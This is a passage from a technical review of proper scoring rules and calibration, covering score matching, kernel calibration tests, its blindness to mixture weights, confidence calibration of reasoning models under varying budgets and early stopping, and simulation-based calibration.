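Both rules belong to a family that Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012) describe in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*. Each member comes from a concave function $\phi$, and its expected penalty exceeds that of an honest report by

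$$\sum_k \bigl[\phi(r_k) + (p_k-r_k)\,\phi'(r_k) - \phi(p_k)\bigr].$$

Each term is the height of a tangent line above the curve $\phi$. A tangent to a concave curve never lies below the curve, so no term is negative, whatever the numbers add up to. Up to a constant, $\phi(s)=-s^2$ gives the squared error and $\phi(s)=-s\log s$ gives the logarithmic score with the mass penalty.

The two rules respond differently when the ratios between the numbers are wrong as well as the total. If $T$ is the total, the repaired logarithmic score equals the ordinary score of the normalized report plus $T-\log T$. This term is smallest at $T=1$ whatever the ratios are, so an evaluator can report the error in the total separately from the error in the ratios. The squared error does not split this way. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an overconfident system reports 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04.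 Multiplying all three reported numbers by 0.58 cuts the system's excess penalty from 0.243 to 0.102, although they then add up to only 0.58. A developer who tunes the scale of a system's scores by squared error can therefore end up with a wrong total that partly compensates for wrong ratios.

### Rules that ignore scale

A scoring rule is homogeneous if multiplying all the numbers in a report by the same positive constant leaves the penalty unchanged. Any rule becomes homogeneous if the evaluator normalizes first. The spherical score is homogeneous without that step:

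$$S(y,r) = -\frac{r_y}{\sqrt{\sum_k r_k^2}} .$$

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) explain the spherical scoring rule geometrically in *Pseudo-Spherical Contrastive Divergence*. If the report and the true probabilities are drawn as arrows from the origin, the expected score depends only on the angle between them and is best when the angle is zero. Every positive multiple of the true probabilities therefore gets the best score, but only one of them sums to one, so the rule is strictly proper for normalized reports.

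The table compares the rules when the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each entry is a report's expected penalty minus that of an honest report.

| Report | Squared error | Log score | Log score plus total | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.54, 0.36 (right ratios, total 1.8) | 0.243 | −0.588 | 0.212 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 (wrong ratios, total 1) | 0.243 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.089 |

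The zero in the first row shows the problem with ignoring scale. A system that treats its top score of 0.90 as a confidence and defers only below 0.8 will act, even though the answer is right only half the time, and still get a perfect spherical score. A homogeneous rule is safe if the system normalizes its scores before deciding, but if it decides using the raw scores, the evaluator needs a rule that also penalizes the total.

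### Outcomes too numerous to sum over

The spherical score still contains a sum over all outcomes. With four answers, or even a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a computer can calculate such a sum almost instantly, so the normalizing constant is no obstacle. But a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, about $10^{30}$, which is too many to add up one by one. An energy-based model assigns each version $x$ an energy $E(x)$ and the probability $e^{-E(x)}/Z$, where the constant $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-E(x)}$ over all versions. For continuous outcomes, the sum becomes an integral. Language models avoid the problem by normalizing one token at a time.

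Yu and colleagues trained energy-based models with a generalized spherical score but still had to estimate part of its gradient from samples generated by the model. To avoid sums over all outcomes, a rule must also be local, meaning it uses the report only at or near the outcome that happened. The ordinary logarithmic score is local but not homogeneous. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces*, point out that no useful proper rule can work from the unnormalized score of the actual outcome alone, so it has to compare that score with others.

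For continuous outcomes, the Hyvärinen score makes this comparison through derivatives. It is named after Aapo Hyvärinen, who published the underlying method in 2005. For a forecast density $q$ on the real line, it is

$$S(x,q) = \frac{d^2}{dx^2}\log q(x) + \frac12\left(\frac{d}{dx}\log q(x)\right)^2 ,$$

and with several dimensions the evaluator adds up these terms over the coordinates. If $q=f/Z$, then $\log q = \log f - \log Z$, and the constant $\log Z$ disappears on differentiation.

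The rule is proper because it measures how well the slopes of two log densities agree. Write $s_q$ for the derivative of $\log q$. (The literature calls this the "score", hence the name "score matching" for Hyvärinen's method.) The Fisher divergence between the true density $p$ and the forecast is

$$\frac12\int p\,(s_p-s_q)^2\,dx = \frac12\int p\,s_p^2\,dx - \int p\,s_p s_q\,dx + \frac12\int p\,s_q^2\,dx .$$

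The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast. The second contains the true slope $s_p$, which nobody knows. But $p\,s_p$ is the derivative $p'$, so integration by parts gives

$$\int p'\,s_q\,dx = \bigl[p\,s_q\bigr]_{-\infty}^{\infty} - \int p\,s_q'\,dx = -\int p\,s_q'\,dx ,$$

provided that $p\,s_q$ vanishes at both ends. What remains is the expected value of $s_q' + \frac12 s_q^2$, which is the Hyvärinen score. Differentiation has removed the unknown constant and integration by parts the unknown true slope, so an evaluator can simply average the score over observed outcomes.

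For a Gaussian forecast with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the score is $-1/v + (x-m)^2/(2v^2)$. If the mean is right and the true variance is 1, the expected score is −0.50 for a forecast with the correct variance. It rises to 4.00 for an overconfident forecast with a variance of 0.25 and to −0.22 for an underconfident one with a variance of 4.

According to Waghmare and Ziegel, score matching is the basis of many recent machine learning methods. Parry and colleagues show that the Hyvärinen score is the simplest of a large family of local rules that do not require the normalizing constant. Such rules exist for every even number of derivatives and for no odd number. In one of their examples, values come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1, and an instrument records each value $x$ with a known probability $k(x)$. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the mean requires an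 integral that depends on the mean. Minimizing the Hyvärinen score instead gives a simple formula, the average of $x_i - \kappa'(x_i)$, where $\kappa$ is the logarithm of $k$.

Discrete outcomes have no derivatives, so Dawid and colleagues use ratios between neighboring outcomes. The evaluator links each outcome to a few others in a graph, and the penalty depends only on the scores of the actual outcome and its neighbors. For a set of yes-or-no variables, an outcome's neighbors can be those that differ from it in exactly one variable. The evaluator then computes the probability of each variable given all the others and applies the Brier score to it. This method is called ratio matching.

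For example, an unnormalized model of two alarms might give a weight of 6 to both ringing, 2 to only the first, 1 to only the second and 1 to neither. If both ring, the model's probability for the first alarm ringing given that the second rang is 6/7, and its probability for the second given that the first rang is 6/8. The penalty is $(1/7)^2 + (1/4)^2 = 0.083$, and multiplying all four weights by a thousand would not change it. With a hundred alarms, the evaluator needs 101 weights per case instead of $2^{100}$. The rule is strictly proper if every combination has positive probability.

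Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score gives the pseudo-likelihood. Statisticians have generally treated it as an approximation to the full likelihood, but Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, argue that it can be used as a proper scoring rule in its own right.

Removing links from the graph lets an evaluator leave out outcomes that nobody can observe. Dawid and colleagues estimate the number of fish in a lake from repeated catches, without knowing how many fish were never caught. They assume that the number of times each fish is caught follows a Poisson distribution, and they cut the link between "caught zero times" and "caught once". The estimated average number of catches per fish is then $(c-f_1)/n$, for $c$ catches, $n$ different fish and $f_1$ fish caught exactly once. If 100 catches yield 80 different fish, 64 of them caught once,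 the estimate is 0.45 catches per fish, which implies about 100/0.45 ≈ 222 fish in the lake. Without the link, the rule gives no information about the weight of "caught zero times", which comes entirely from the Poisson assumption.

### A calibration test that uses only slopes

An average Hyvärinen score can rank forecasters, but like every proper score it mixes calibration with sharpness. Binning does not help separate the two when each forecast is a whole density, since few forecasts are alike. *Calibration Tests Beyond Classification* (Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten, 2021) defines a model as calibrated in this setting if, among the cases that receive a given forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. To test this, Widmann et al. imagine drawing an artificial outcome from every forecast. If the model is calibrated, forecasts paired with their real outcomes have the same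 distribution as forecasts paired with their artificial ones.

Their statistic compares the two kinds of pairs with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two objects are. Computing the statistic requires averages over each forecast distribution. If the forecasts are unnormalized, the evaluator usually has to approximate these averages separately for each forecast with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits outcomes in proportion to their probability.

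*Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* (Glaser, Widmann and colleagues, 2023) removes these averages with a statistic called the kernel calibration-conditional Stein discrepancy. The intended users are scientists who infer a simulator's parameters from data, although simulation also gives them other ways to check such inferences.

The first step is to treat a calibration test as a special case of a conditional goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether an outcome $y$ follows a proposed distribution given some other variable $z$. For calibration, the forecast is both $z$ and the proposed distribution. An existing test of this kind, by Wittawat Jitkrittum and colleagues, uses only the slopes of the log densities.

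That test works because of an identity named after the statistician Charles Stein. If $y$ really follows the density $p$, then for any smooth function $g$ for which $p\,g$ vanishes at both ends,

$$E\bigl[s_p(y)\,g(y) + g'(y)\bigr] = \int (p'g + p\,g')\,dy = \int (p\,g)'\,dy = 0 .$$

For a Gaussian forecast with mean $m$ and variance $v$, choosing $g(y)=y-m$ turns the left side into $1 - E[(y-m)^2]/v$, which compares the forecast variance with the actual squared error. If the forecast variance is 1 but the squared error averages 2, the result is −1 instead of 0.

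The statistic combines many such checks. Let $s_i$ be the slope of forecast $p_i$ at its own outcome $y_i$, and let $l$ be a kernel that compares outcomes $y_i$ and $y_j$. For outcomes on the real line, the statistic is an average over all pairs of cases:

$$\hat C = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} k(p_i,p_j)\left[\,l\,s_i s_j + s_i\frac{\partial l}{\partial y_j} + s_j\frac{\partial l}{\partial y_i} + \frac{\partial^2 l}{\partial y_i\,\partial y_j}\right].$$

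Its expected value is zero for a calibrated model. The kernel $k$ compares forecasts and serves the same purpose as the bins in ECE. It gives the most weight to pairs with similar forecasts, so that opposite errors on different kinds of cases don't cancel.

The kernel $k$ must also work without normalizing constants. Glaser and colleagues compute the average squared difference between the slopes of two forecasts $p$ and $q$ at points drawn from a fixed base distribution $\nu$, such as a standard Gaussian:

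$$k(p,q) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\int (s_p-s_q)^2\,d\nu\right).$$

The ordinary Fisher divergence would require samples from the forecasts, whereas a standard Gaussian is easy to sample. The slopes of two Gaussian forecasts with variance 1 and means 0 and 1 differ by 1 everywhere, so their similarity is 0.61 when $\sigma=1$. If the means are 0 and 3, it is 0.01. A second version smooths the slope differences because sampling error may grow quickly with the number of dimensions.

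The last step is to set the threshold for rejection. Even a calibrated model rarely gets a statistic of exactly zero in a finite sample, so the evaluator approximates the statistic's distribution under calibration by recomputing it many times with random weights on the cases, a procedure called the wild bootstrap. The test rejects calibration if the original statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of the recomputed values, which should happen to about 5 percent of calibrated models.

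Glaser and colleagues tried the test on four kinds of synthetic data, with 100 data sets per setting and 500 bootstrap samples for each. On calibrated forecasts, the false rejection rate stayed within 5 percent apart from sampling noise. With 100 data sets, that noise has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. They measured power, the share of miscalibrated models that a test rejects, in settings such as these:

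- **Wrong variance.** The forecast variance was up to eleven times the true one for some inputs. The earlier kernel test rejected such forecasts more often in small samples, but the new test's rejection rate was close to 100 percent with 256 or more cases.
- **Wrong mean.** The forecasts left out a curved term, which put their mean off by up to 0.4 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1. The two tests had very similar power.

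These conditions favored the earlier test because all the forecasts were Gaussian, so it could compute its averages exactly. Glaser and colleagues also estimated the averages from two draws of an untuned random walk, which the new test does not need. With 200 cases per data set, the earlier test then no longer kept its false rejection rate at 5 percent.

The claim that the new test is faster than the earlier one is based on how much computation each needs, not on measured running times. With 256 cases and ten base points, the new test requires 2,816 slope evaluations and simple arithmetic on 32,640 pairs. The earlier test needs a separate random walk for each of the 256 forecasts. The experiments used only Gaussian forecasts, so they did not show how well the new test works on unnormalized densities with many peaks, where it would be most useful.

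### Blindness to the weights of separate peaks

Densities with many peaks are a problem for every method that relies on slopes. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) noted that score matching cannot determine the relative weights of two disconnected components. Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020) analyzed the problem for several slope-based methods in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*.

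The standard example is a mixture of two distant Gaussians. *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (Zhang, Key and colleagues, 2022) places them at −5 and 5, each with standard deviation 1. The true density puts 20 percent of its probability on the left peak, and the forecast puts 80 percent there. Near the left peak, the forecast density is almost exactly $0.8\,g(x)$, where $g$ is the left Gaussian. Its logarithm is $\log 0.8 + \log g(x)$, and differentiation removes $\log 0.8$ just as it removes $\log Z$. The slopes of the two log densities differ noticeably only around zero, and only about 3 outcomes in 100,000 fall between −1 and 1.

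Wenliang and Kanagawa calculated how small the Fisher divergence can be when a forecast gives two peaks the wrong weights. When the true weights were equal and the forecast gave one peak only 0.1 percent, the divergence was 0.00000076. The logarithmic score gives the same forecast an expected excess penalty of about 2.8. In another case, all the data came from one peak while the forecast put 99.9 percent of its probability on the other, and the divergence was only 0.0000016.

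The Hyvärinen score remains strictly proper for these Gaussians because their tails overlap slightly, but the penalty for wrong weights is too small to measure. Zhang and colleagues prove that the divergence is exactly zero for any pair of weights if the two components do not overlap. The problem also occurs with discrete outcomes. In *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022), a discrete version of the divergence was roughly constant across all mixing weights for two well-separated Poisson distributions.

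The calibration test of Glaser and colleagues has the same weakness. If a model gives the same two-peaked forecast in every case, their statistic reduces to a kernel Stein discrepancy, and Wenliang and Kanagawa proved that Stein discrepancies of this kind approach zero along with the Fisher divergence. Choosing a base distribution $\nu$ with probability between the peaks helps the kernel $k$ distinguish forecasts that weight the peaks differently, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the rest of the statistic uses slopes only at the observed outcomes, which almost never fall between the peaks.

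This matters most when one peak is a rare hazard. Suppose a control system forecasts the pressure in a vessel, with one peak for normal operation and another for a dangerous surge. The true probability of a surge is 5 percent, but the forecast gives 0.1 percent. If a missed surge costs 100 times as much as asking an operator, the system should ask whenever the probability of a surge exceeds 1 percent. Because its forecast is below that threshold, it acts without asking, at an average cost five times that of asking. A slope-based measure can hardly distinguish this forecast from a correct one.

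Such a measure would detect a forecast that left out the surge peak entirely. In the example with peaks at −5 and 5, omitting a peak that holds 5 percent of the data gives a Fisher divergence of about 2.5. But including that peak with the right shape and a tiny weight removes nearly all of the divergence.

Counting outcomes is a more direct check. The forecast implies one surge in 1,000 cases, and about 50 will happen. But to compare these numbers, the evaluator needs the forecast's total probability for the surge region, which requires the relative size of two integrals. Sampling does not estimate this probability reliably. Wenliang and Kanagawa tried four sampling algorithms on the two-Gaussian problem, and all had difficulty finding the right proportions. For training, *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* suggests sorting the data into clusters, fitting a model to each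 and weighting the models by the number of cases. If the hazard is very rare, even the weight for its cluster will be uncertain.

Another remedy is to fill the gap between the peaks by mixing both the data and the model with a broad distribution that covers all of them. Zhang and colleagues show that this makes the divergence smallest at the correct weights. They trained an energy-based model on four separated Gaussians with weights from 0.1 to 0.4, and the expected excess logarithmic score fell from 3.52 with ordinary score matching to 0.17 with their method. But they trained the model on the mixed data and subtracted the broad distribution afterwards, which required computing the normalizing constant once. Applying the mixed divergence to a finished model also requires the constant, because the broad distribution must be mixed with the model's normalized density.

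Adding noise to the data has a similar effect. Diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step, learn slopes at many noise levels. At high noise levels the peaks overlap, and the slopes there depend on the weights. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) reports that the diffusion training loss stays sensitive to the weights where the classical score-matching loss does not. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) cautions that some insensitivity may persist, because the peaks remain separate at some noise levels and training averages over all levels. It also shows that matching second derivatives doesn't help. These results concern training, but an evaluator who has only a finished energy-based model generally cannot compute the slopes of its noisy version.

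### What a rejection means for deferral

Even where the peaks overlap, a calibration test shows only whether to reject the model, while a deferral rule requires the size of the error. With enough data, the test will reject a model for an error too small to change any decision, such as reporting 0.95 when the true probability is 0.96. It may also fail to reject a model with large errors when there is little data. In the wrong-variance experiment, the new test failed in this way more often than the earlier one.

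The statistic's value doesn't measure how large the miscalibration is, because it is computed from slopes, which have units. If an evaluator converts all outcomes from meters to centimeters and rescales the kernels and the base distribution to match, the statistic shrinks by a factor of 10,000. The rejection threshold shrinks by the same factor, so the test result stays the same. To set a deferral threshold, the evaluator has to turn the forecast into the probability of a specific event, such as a surge, and compare that probability with how often the event happens.

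## Confidence from reasoning or inference stopped early

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. An evaluator can interrupt it after any number of tokens and ask for an answer and its confidence in that answer. The confidences it reports after 500 tokens and after 4,000 are different forecasts because they rest on different information. They may also concern different events, because if the model changes its answer in between, each confidence is about a different answer being right.

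In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) write confidence before reasoning as $P(c=1 \mid x)$ and confidence afterwards as $P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat y)$, where $c=1$ means a right answer, $x$ is the question, $z$ the reasoning and $\hat y$ the answer. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, the best forecast before reasoning is 0.6 for every attempt. Afterwards it might be 0.9 for six attempts and 0.15 for the other four, which also averages 0.6. Both sets of forecasts can be perfectly calibrated, but only the later set helps to decide which attempts to trust. Finlay and colleagues trained models to state both confidences, comparing the first with the share of attempts that succeeded and the second with the result of the single attempt. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5 percent relative to the best method that used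 only one confidence.

Mixing reasoning budgets in one evaluation can hide calibration errors. If reports of 0.8 are right 70 percent of the time after short reasoning and 90 percent after long reasoning, an equal mixture is right 80 percent of the time. The mixture's ECE is 0, although the ECE at each budget is 0.10. A system that defers when confidence is below 0.75 would act on all the short-budget answers, although it should defer them because they are right only 70 percent of the time.

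### Calibration as a function of the budget

Hiremath and Hiremath therefore define every measure for a given budget $B$, the maximum number of reasoning tokens. Let $\hat a(q,B)$ be the model's answer to question $q$, $\hat p(q,B)$ its confidence and $a^*(q)$ the right answer. Then

$$\text{Acc}(B) = P\bigl[\hat a(q,B)=a^*(q)\bigr], \qquad \text{Conf}(B) = E\bigl[\hat p(q,B)\bigr],$$

$$\text{ECE}(B) = E\,\Bigl|\,\hat p(q,B) - P\bigl[\hat a(q,B)=a^*(q) \mid \hat p(q,B)\bigr]\Bigr| .$$

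The difference Conf($B$) − Acc($B$) is the overconfidence gap.

The study tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trap questions, such as whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply "all C are A". Four prompts set the reasoning budget by asking for a direct answer, two or three sentences of reasoning, a step-by-step solution, or several approaches with checks. These budgets correspond to roughly 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens. The model answered each question three times per budget and then gave its confidence as a number. The mean confidence in the table is the sum of the published accuracy and gap.

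| Budget | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The last two columns contradict each other. ECE averages the absolute gaps of the bins, so it can't be smaller than the absolute value of the overall gap. If the gaps are right, the ECE was at least 0.49 without reasoning and at least 0.24 at every other budget. Hiremath and Hiremath conclude from the published ECEs that light reasoning is the most dangerous setting. The gaps suggest that answering without reasoning is much worse and that light reasoning is about as good as heavy reasoning. Confidence was above 0.95 at every budget, so the gap varied mostly because accuracy did.

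Even the gaps are uncertain, because only 574 of 1,368 replies contained a usable answer and confidence, and the usable share may have differed between budgets. The larger Llama-3.3-70B had a gap of 0.155, but it was tested only without reasoning. The definitions are sound, but these data do not establish how ECE($B$) changes with $B$.

### Conflicting results on longer reasoning

Better evidence that reasoning helps comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same base models, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. On factual questions, they also cut the reasoning at every tenth of its length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. In most cases, calibration improved steadily as they kept more of the reasoning, although accuracy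 hardly changed. Considering alternatives and backtracking seem to matter most. When they removed both from one model's reasoning, its ECE on trivia questions rose from 0.042 to 0.161, while accuracy stayed at 73 percent. Forcing models to continue by appending "Wait" did not necessarily improve calibration further.

The final length of a chain of reasoning is unknown until the model finishes, so no one can set a limit of a tenth of that length in advance. The result therefore describes how confidence develops within a chain, and a fixed limit of 500 tokens could give different results.

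Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report the opposite. Their models read statements from United Nations climate reports and guessed how much confidence the experts who wrote them had assigned to each. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, larger reasoning budgets made these guesses more overconfident. But the study measures how well a model can guess the experts' confidence in a statement, not whether its confidence in its own answers is accurate.

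Other studies find little or no trend. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5 at low, standard and high reasoning effort and obtained Brier scores of 0.141, 0.117 and 0.121. These scores mix calibration with sharpness, so the improvement over low effort could come from either. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked LLMs for population statistics with 95 percent intervals. The intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time, with no significant trend across effort levels. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), by contrast, more effort generally improved the calibration of forecast intervals, though GPT-5.1 gained little.

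Hobor and colleagues also show how a small token budget can distort the comparison. With 2,000 tokens, a DeepSeek reasoning model ran out before giving a usable reply to 88.8 percent of the questions. Its median error on the rest was 5.9 percent, compared with 24.2 percent at 16,000 tokens, when it answered everything. The model looks more accurate with the smaller budget because it mostly finished the easy questions. An evaluator who compares budgets should use the same questions for each and count a missing answer as a deferral.

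These studies differ too much in their tasks and measures to support a general rule about whether longer reasoning improves or harms calibration. A developer who changes the reasoning budget therefore has to measure calibration again.

### Stopping when confidence is high

Many systems decide case by case when to stop reasoning. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) surveys stopping rules, including ones that stop a model once its confidence in a trial answer passes a threshold. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that five reasoning models generated 41 to 52 percent of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer, so stopping earlier could avoid much of this computation. But a confidence threshold stops the model only when its confidence is high, and a signal that is calibrated at every fixed step can be badly overconfident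 at those stopping points.

Suppose a system proposes 200 answers, of which 100 are right, and checks each one repeatedly. At every step, an independent check assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 90 percent of the right answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones. It assigns 0.1 to the others. At any fixed step, 90 right and 10 wrong answers get 0.9, so the confidence is calibrated. Now suppose the system accepts an answer the first time its confidence reaches 0.9.

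| Steps allowed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy at a confidence of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 99 | 19 | 84% |
| 5 | 100 | 41 | 71% |
| 10 | 100 | 65 | 61% |

Each additional step gives wrong answers another chance to be accepted. Answers accepted later are also less accurate. All accepted answers have a confidence of 0.9, but those accepted at step 1 are right 90 percent of the time, those accepted at step 2 are right 50 percent of the time, and those accepted at step 3 are right 10 percent of the time.

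The signal fails because each check ignores the earlier ones. A confidence of 0.1 followed by 0.9 should combine to 0.5, which would not trigger the rule. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) defines a stricter form of calibration for repeated forecasts of the same event, in which each forecast must be right given all the forecasts so far. The paper proves that this holds exactly when the forecasts, followed by the outcome, form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value.

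Forecasts of this kind remain calibrated under early stopping. Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, let $X_m$ be its probability given the history up to step $m$, and let $T$ be a stopping step that depends only on the history so far and never exceeds $B$. For any reported value $c$,

$$E\bigl[(Y-X_T)\,\mathbf 1\{X_T=c\}\bigr] = \sum_{m=1}^{B} E\bigl[(Y-X_m)\,\mathbf 1\{T=m,\;X_m=c\}\bigr] = 0 .$$

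Each term in the sum is zero because the history up to step $m$ determines whether $T=m$ and $X_m=c$, and the average of $Y$ given that history is $X_m$. *CGES* (2025) uses this argument for a method that samples answers from a language model until one of them is probable enough. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves the equivalent result for Bayesian posterior odds under any stopping rule that is certain to end. Both results assume that the probabilities are correct at each fixed step given everything observed so far, which is not guaranteed for a language model's confidence.

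Some evidence suggests that a system's confidence partway through its computation is not the probability that its answer is correct given the computation so far. If it were, average confidence in a fixed wrong answer could not rise over time. *SanSi* (2026) tested a model that runs its input through the same layers several times and found that confidence kept rising after the answers had settled, even when they were wrong. Stopping at a confidence threshold did no better than using a fixed number of passes at any setting.

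Min and colleagues warn that confidence can pass its threshold while a model is still exploring or correcting itself. When they tested an existing rule that stops reasoning at a confidence threshold, three models scored only 0.1 to 3.1 percentage points lower than with full reasoning, averaged over five benchmarks. But these averages include answers that never reached the threshold, so they do not measure how often the answers accepted at high confidence were right, which is the figure a deferral rule depends on.

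One remedy is to calibrate the complete procedure, including the stopping rule. *Active Spiking Perception* (2026) calibrates the score at the stopping time as a single variable. In the example with ten steps, the evaluator would run the rule on labeled cases, find that 61 percent of the accepted answers are right, and replace 0.9 with 0.61. Recording the stopping step as well would recover the more informative values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Stopping times are also informative in practice. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026), right answers came from shorter chains with stable confidence, and wrong answers came from longer chains with fluctuating confidence.

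This remedy works only if new cases resemble the labeled ones. In *LEV* (2026), a model with repeated layers was right on 94.8 percent of the calibration questions where it stopped after one pass. On new data, the figure was 78.9 percent at almost the same confidence. Low confidence may be a reason to ask a person, but *LEV* also found that it is a poor guide to whether more computation would help. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 for separating right answers from wrong ones, but only 0.46 to 0.61 for separating wrong answers that more passes would fix from those they wouldn't.

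### Early exit with e-processes

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, propose a stopping rule that needs no labeled data. After each paragraph of reasoning, they force the model to give a trial answer. Their main signal $s_t$ is the number of consecutive identical trial answers, capped at eight and divided by eight, with some smoothing. The rule compares this signal with its own slow moving average $e_t$ and turns the difference into a bet:

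$$E_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1+\lambda_i\,\phi_i), \qquad \phi_i = s_i - e_i .$$

$E_t$ is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the signal will be above its average. The stake $\lambda_i$ is between 0 and ½ and depends only on earlier steps. The system stops and gives its current answer when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where the user chooses $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is 10. With a stake of ½ and differences of 0.5, wealth grows by a quarter per step and reaches the threshold after eleven steps. A second gambler bets that the signal will fall, and the system abstains if the second gambler's wealth reaches its own limit first.

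The guarantee applies when the signal has no tendency to exceed its average, so that the expected value of $\phi_t$ given the past is never positive. The expected wealth then never grows:

$$E[E_t \mid \text{past}] = E_{t-1}\bigl(1+\lambda_t\,E[\phi_t\mid\text{past}]\bigr) \le E_{t-1} .$$

The probability that such wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, by Ville's inequality. The bound covers all steps at once, so the system can check after every paragraph without raising the false alarm rate.

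A false alarm here means stopping when the signal had no upward tendency. If the model settles on a wrong answer, its trial answers become more stable, so the theorem's condition fails and the theorem sets no limit on how often the system stops. Lee and colleagues state this limitation and measure the resulting errors for three models on four sets of mathematics problems. Runs that stopped on a wrong answer when full reasoning would have given the right one made up 26 percent of all runs at $\alpha=0.1$ and 13 percent at $\alpha=0.01$. These figures exclude runs that would have ended in a wrong answer anyway.

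The same $\alpha$ also gives different error rates on different problems. At $\alpha=0.1$, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model made such errors in 16 percent of runs on one problem set and 41 percent on another. Lee and colleagues also prove a weaker bound of $\alpha c$ for signals that do tend to rise, where $c$ is a limit on the expected final wealth. They estimate that $c$ ranges from 158 to 1,118 for the stopping rule, so even at $\alpha=0.01$ the bound is above 1 and any error rate would satisfy it.

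The method saves computation. When allowed to abstain and limited to at most half the tokens of full reasoning, it answered 57.4 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 44.1 percent for the best of three rules, each calibrated on 50 labeled problems. Full reasoning answered 72.6 percent correctly. A system that must limit its error rate still needs labeled cases, and Lee and colleagues recommend adding a calibration step for this.

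### Simulation-based calibration

Approximate Bayesian inference also stops early. A Bayesian analysis combines a prior distribution for an unknown parameter with data to obtain a posterior distribution. Computing the exact posterior often requires an intractable normalizing constant, so analysts approximate the posterior, for example with a random walk that they stop after a limited number of steps. The result is hard to check against reality because nobody observes the true parameter.

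Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, check the algorithm on simulated data, for which the true parameter is known:

1. Draw a parameter $\tilde\theta$ from the prior.
2. Simulate data $y$ from the model with that parameter.
3. Run the algorithm on $y$ and draw $L$ values from its approximate posterior.
4. Record the rank of $\tilde\theta$, the number of these values that are below it.
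5. Repeat many times and check that all ranks from 0 to $L$ are equally common.

The check works because, given $y$, the true parameter is a draw from the exact posterior. If the algorithm is exact, $\tilde\theta$ and the $L$ values all come from the same distribution, so every rank of $\tilde\theta$ is equally likely. An approximate posterior that is too narrow produces too many ranks near 0 and $L$, one that is too wide produces too many in the middle, and a biased one skews the ranks toward one end.

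If a parameter has a standard normal prior and we take a single measurement $y$ of it with normal noise of variance 1, the exact posterior has mean $y/2$ and variance ½. If an algorithm finds the right mean but half the correct standard deviation, 41 percent of the true parameters fall outside its central 90 percent intervals, instead of 10 percent.

But an algorithm that ignores the data and returns the prior also passes, because the true parameter and the $L$ values are then all independent draws from the prior, so the ranks are again uniform. Truncated inference does this if each random walk starts from an independent draw from the prior and stops before its first step. The algorithm can therefore pass before taking any steps and fail after a few.

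The prior passes because it is calibrated but not sharp. The kernel tests for calibration also miss this lack of sharpness. A proper scoring rule detects it. In the example, the expected logarithmic score is 0.35 worse for the prior than for the exact posterior. Ranking a quantity that involves the data also reveals the problem. The true parameter is closer to the measurement than a random draw from the prior is about 70 percent of the time, compared with half the time for a draw from the exact posterior.

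Uniform ranks also describe an average over data sets simulated from the prior and the model. The algorithm may still fail on the analyst's own data set, particularly if the model is wrong.

### Logical induction

Probabilities can also describe uncertainty about facts that a long enough computation would settle, such as a distant digit of π. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues construct an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day as it computes more. They treat the probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and the prices must prevent any trader with an efficiently computable strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

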